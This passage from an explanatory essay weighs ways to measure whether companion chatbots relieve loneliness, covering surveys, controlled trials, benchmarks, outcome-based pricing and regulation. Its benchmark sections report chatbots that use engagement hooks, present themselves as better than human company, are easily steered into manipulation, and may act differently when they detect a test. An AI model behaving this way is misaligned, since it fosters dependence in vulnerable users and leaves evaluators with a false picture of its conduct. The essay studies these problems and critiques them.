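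They also consider the objection that their proposal is paternalistic. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges them, and they could always overrule it. This respects users' choices, but many of the people the proposal would help may not choose a chatbot that challenges them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, more than half picked the agreeable one.

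### Asking people why they leave

The cheapest measure is a question on the cancellation page asking why users are leaving. Their answers can separate "I no longer need it" from "it didn't help" and "it costs too much", while revealing very little private information. Hinge similarly asks whether a date took place, but it asks people who are still using the app.

The reasons people give when they cancel would be an imprecise measure. Some people tick whatever comes first, and someone whose subscription ends because a bank card expires never sees the question. Forgetful subscribers may cancel months after they stopped using the chatbot, when they hardly remember why they stopped. If managers' bonuses depended on the answers, managers could put "I got what I needed" at the top of the list. They could also try to keep people subscribed by offering a discount to anyone who mentions the price.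 Shuffling the options and telephoning a few former users would help with some of these problems.

Even an honest answer doesn't show that the chatbot caused the change. Ruth no longer needs it, but she might have joined a choir without using it.

### Loneliness compared with a control group

To measure what a chatbot contributed, a company needs to compare its users with similar people who went without it, or without one of its features. Large technology companies already have the systems to do this. Kohavi reports in *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years* that Bing kept 10% of eligible users out of its experiments and changed the group once a year. A companion app could withhold evening notifications from a random group for six months, then ask all users to complete a loneliness questionnaire.

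The control group matters because people tend to sign up when they are loneliest, and many would feel better later anyway. If loneliness fell from 60 to 50 among users with the feature and from 60 to 52 among those without it, the feature would account for 2 points of the 10-point drop.

Detecting effects this small requires many participants. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*δ*² people, where *δ* is the effect size the researchers want a good chance of detecting. That means 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2, about the size of the daily relief in De Freitas and colleagues' one-week experiment, and 6,400 for an effect of 0.05. Most academic trials can't recruit that many, but an app with 300,000 monthly users could split them in half and have enough people in each group even if only one in ten answered.

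The company would also have to survey people who had cancelled. Otherwise the version that helped most might look worst, because the people it had helped would be missing from the results. The company could also cheat by measuring loneliness right after a chat, when relief is strongest.

Withholding one feature doesn't show whether the whole chatbot helps. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, call for trials in which some people use no AI, since comparing kinds of AI use can't answer that question. A company could run such a trial by giving free subscriptions to a random half of the people on a waiting list. It would need to ensure that nobody in serious distress was left waiting for help.

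The questionnaires would give the company a record of its users' mental state. Users might reasonably worry about who would get that record, given that Character.AI's creditors had an interest in selling its users' chats.

### Time with other people

A loneliness score can also stay the same while someone's social life shrinks. Ruan and colleagues point out that she may spend fewer hours with people she loves, or have fewer people to call when she is ill. A chatbot that eases the feeling of loneliness could hide this loss.

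Measuring time with other people would reward a chatbot for sending Ruth to choir practice. The company could ask her once a week how many hours she spent with friends or family. It could get a more exact figure from her phone's location and call records, but these would also reveal whom she sees, and her friends never agreed to that. The weekly question is probably good enough for comparing two large random groups, because many individual errors will average out.

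More time with people isn't always better. Someone leaving a violent partner, for example, should see less of him. A company that rewarded only the number of hours users spend with people might also end up with a chatbot that nags users to see people. Asking users whether they enjoyed that time would help with both problems. Housebound users would lower the average, but randomly assigning users to two versions of the chatbot would put similar numbers of them in each group, so they wouldn't make one version look worse.

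### Recommendations from former users

People who have left a chatbot are in some ways its best judges, since they no longer depend on it. A company could ask them three months after they leave whether they would recommend the chatbot to a friend in the same position, or count the people who join through their invitations.

If every ten people who left with their need met brought in three new subscribers, 1,000 users of the soothing chatbot would bring in 60 and 1,000 users of the resolving one would bring in 225. Unlike the other measures, referrals bring in revenue, so a company has a selfish reason to care about them.

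Invitations become a less reliable measure once a company pays for them, because people may send them just for the payment. The company also learns that an invited friend may be lonely, and it learns this before she has agreed to anything.

### Benchmarks for chatbots' behaviour

All these measures depend on users' cooperation, and most take weeks. A benchmark tests a chatbot on a fixed set of conversations and can be run before release without involving users. *INTIMA* (2025) labels replies that try to keep a user talking, present the chatbot as better than human company, or suggest talking to a person instead. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to separate the substance of a chatbot's support from its warmth, because a warm reply can still be sycophantic.

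In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. They checked the replies for nine kinds of behaviour. One is the "engagement hook", a tactic that prolongs a conversation or encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for. Another is offering the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships.

The best results improved quickly. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed 67.3% of the checks, while Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%, the lowest rate of any model. Grok 4.7 also did best on 229 longer conversations that Huang and colleagues kept secret, whereas companies could have trained newer models on the opening messages, which had been public since May 2026. Setting models to reason for longer before replying made almost no difference.

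Some of the standards are open to dispute. On average, models failed 63% of the checks on whether they replace human relationships, but a chatbot can fail just by presenting itself as able to comfort someone in distress. That comfort may be the main benefit for a housebound user with nobody else to talk to.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through 809 tests drawn from 26 benchmarks. For each test, a language model played teenagers and adults in 60 six-turn conversations, and another model judged the replies. The chatbots usually supported users well. In 93% of the relevant conversations, they coached users on setting boundaries and confiding in people they trusted. But they avoided inviting the user to continue or return in only 1.7%.

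In one conversation, a simulated user who felt that her sister hadn't listened to her pressed Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash to compare itself with the sister. It called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

The one-in-60 result comes from scenarios that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues designed as stress tests, so it doesn't mean that chatbots do this in nearly every ordinary conversation. A test this hard to pass may also count harmless offers of further help as failures. The judging model agreed with most human experts in 83% of the cases they reviewed. Models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

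A good score for a model doesn't guarantee a good companion app, because the app's maker adds its own instructions. HumaneBench, another benchmark, shows how much those instructions can matter. Only four of the 15 models it tested kept their safeguards under pressure, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. Most behaved safely by default but were easy to steer into manipulation, according to Rumage (2025) in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*.

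Who runs a benchmark also matters. In the mPACT benchmark, trained psychologists hold longer conversations with chatbots, which is more realistic than a single prompt. But leading AI companies pay its maker, Mpathic, for advice, as Axios reports in *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

Benchmarks are most useful for ruling out bad behavior. A company could refuse to release a version that pleads with users to stay, however well it did in an A/B test. But a chatbot could pass every benchmark and still never suggest something that would meet a user's need, such as joining a choir.

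### Return on flourishing

Ruan and colleagues want companies to judge AI products by a "return on flourishing", modelled on financial return. It equals Δ*F*/*C*, where Δ*F* is the change in people's flourishing compared with what would have happened otherwise, and *C* is the resources invested. They divide flourishing into six parts: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being.

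Dividing the gain in flourishing by cost can favour trivial products. A chatbot that costs $10 per user and raises flourishing by 3 points returns 0.3 points per dollar. A one-cent text message that raises it by 0.01 points returns 1 point per dollar, though hardly anyone would notice the benefit.

Ruan and colleagues say that, in addition to using the ratio, a company should check four things before expanding a product. It should check that no part of flourishing has fallen below an agreed minimum, that no group has suffered an unacceptable loss, that the result holds under other reasonable assumptions, and that no practical alternative does better. The minimum for each part is the most useful check for companion chatbots, because it would stop a company from treating an improvement in users' mood as making up for the loss of their friendships.

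They also suggest that an AI system could pursue a weighted sum of profit and flourishing. Suppose the soothing chatbot earns $100 per user and adds 1 point of flourishing, while the resolving one earns $50 and adds 3 points. The resolving chatbot scores higher only if the company values a point at more than $25. Somebody has to set that value explicitly, and a company's shareholders may prefer a lower one. Ruan and colleagues have not yet tested the approach in practice, and they warn against using it as an automatic reward for AI systems.

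### Payment per resolved case

Outcome-based pricing would give companies a financial reason to resolve problems. It is already common in customer service. For example, the software company Intercom offers a $49 monthly plan for its chatbot Fin that covers 50 resolved customer problems, and charges businesses $0.99 for each additional one.

It is hard to decide what counts as resolved. According to Fin, a case counts if the customer confirms that the answer helped or asks for nothing more within 24 hours. A customer who leaves in frustration therefore counts as a success, unless Fin detects her frustration and passes her to a person. If she later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin removes the charge. Pluno, a software vendor with its own interest in the matter, complains that a customer who gives up costs as much as one whose problem was fixed.

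Suppose 40 customers say that Fin helped and another 30 stop replying, 10 of them because they have given up. The business pays $69.30 for 70 resolutions but gets only 60, so each actual resolution costs about $1.16.

Before counting a request as resolved, Zendesk waits for up to 72 hours of silence from the customer and has a language model check whether the answer dealt with the request, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. In May 2026 it promised to charge only for resolutions that a separate AI model had verified, according to TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software*. That model also belongs to Zendesk, however, so the company still judges the work it charges for.

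Under these rules, if each of Ruth's evening chats were a new conversation and she always ended it with thanks, the company could bill $29.70 for thirty resolutions in the March when she stayed lonely, but only $5.94 for six in the March when she made a friend. If all her chats formed one long conversation, each return would cancel the previous charge, and the company would earn 99 cents once she stopped coming back, even if she stopped because she had given up.

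### Payment for fewer symptoms

A health insurer could pay for improvement in patients' symptoms instead of for finished conversations. Patients would complete a standard questionnaire before treatment and again some weeks later, and the contract would set a price for any improvement.

The Therabot trial shows why such a contract needs a comparison group. Over four weeks, depression scores fell by 6.1 points among patients who used the chatbot and by 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. At $50 a point, an insurer that paid for the whole improvement would pay $305 per patient, including $130 for improvement that would probably have happened anyway. If it paid only for the difference between the groups, it would pay $175.

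A seller could still profit by choosing patients who were likely to recover, or by hinting at which answers would count as progress. Random assignment deals with the first problem, and an independent assessor would help with the second. The insurer should also wait before paying, because relief can fade. An employer that bought the service should see only group averages; otherwise its staff would have good reason not to answer honestly.

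### Why lonely individuals are harder to sell to

An insurer can compare hundreds of patients, but Ruth has no comparison group, so she and the company have no way to agree on what the chatbot achieved. Loneliness also has no standard endpoint, since one new friend may be enough for Ruth while someone else may have a dozen and still be lonely.

A success fee would also have to be large. In the original comparison, the soothing chatbot earned $50 more per user than the resolving one. If both companies also charged a fee for each user whose need had gone away, that fee would have to be about $91 for the resolving chatbot to earn as much (100 + 0.2 × 91 ≈ 50 + 0.75 × 91).

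Few people would want to be charged $91 for having made a friend, and Ruth could avoid the fee by saying she was still lonely. If half the people who owed the fee did that, the company would have to double it to bring in the same amount. The company could check her answer by monitoring her social life, but she would then be paying for that monitoring.

A fixed price for a three-month programme would be easier to sell. If Ruth paid $50 at the start, the company would gain nothing by keeping her lonely into the summer. It would also gain nothing directly by helping her, so its incentive to help would have to come from recommendations or its reputation.

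Larger buyers have better options. A university could offer a chatbot to a random half of its new students and pay the provider according to how much less lonely those students were by spring than the other half. The university might think this worthwhile if lonely students were more likely to drop out. It is less obvious who would pay on behalf of a lonely adult living alone.

### Legal limits on designing for dependence

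China has gone furthest in restricting the design of companion chatbots. Since July 15, 2026, its rules have barred them from excessively catering to users, inducing "emotional dependence or addiction", or damaging users' real relationships, according to TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful*. The chatbots must also undergo safety evaluations.

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, as Rijo explains. When a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. By OpenAI's figures, fewer than 2% of teenagers chat with ChatGPT for three hours at a stretch, so if companion apps are similar, few young users will see the reminder.

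From July 2027, the California law will also require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures could reveal a good deal about emergencies, but not whether users became less lonely.

China's broader wording comes closer to what critics of companion chatbots fear, but it is harder to apply because a regulator has to distinguish dependence from ordinary fondness, and hours of use are a poor way to tell the two apart.
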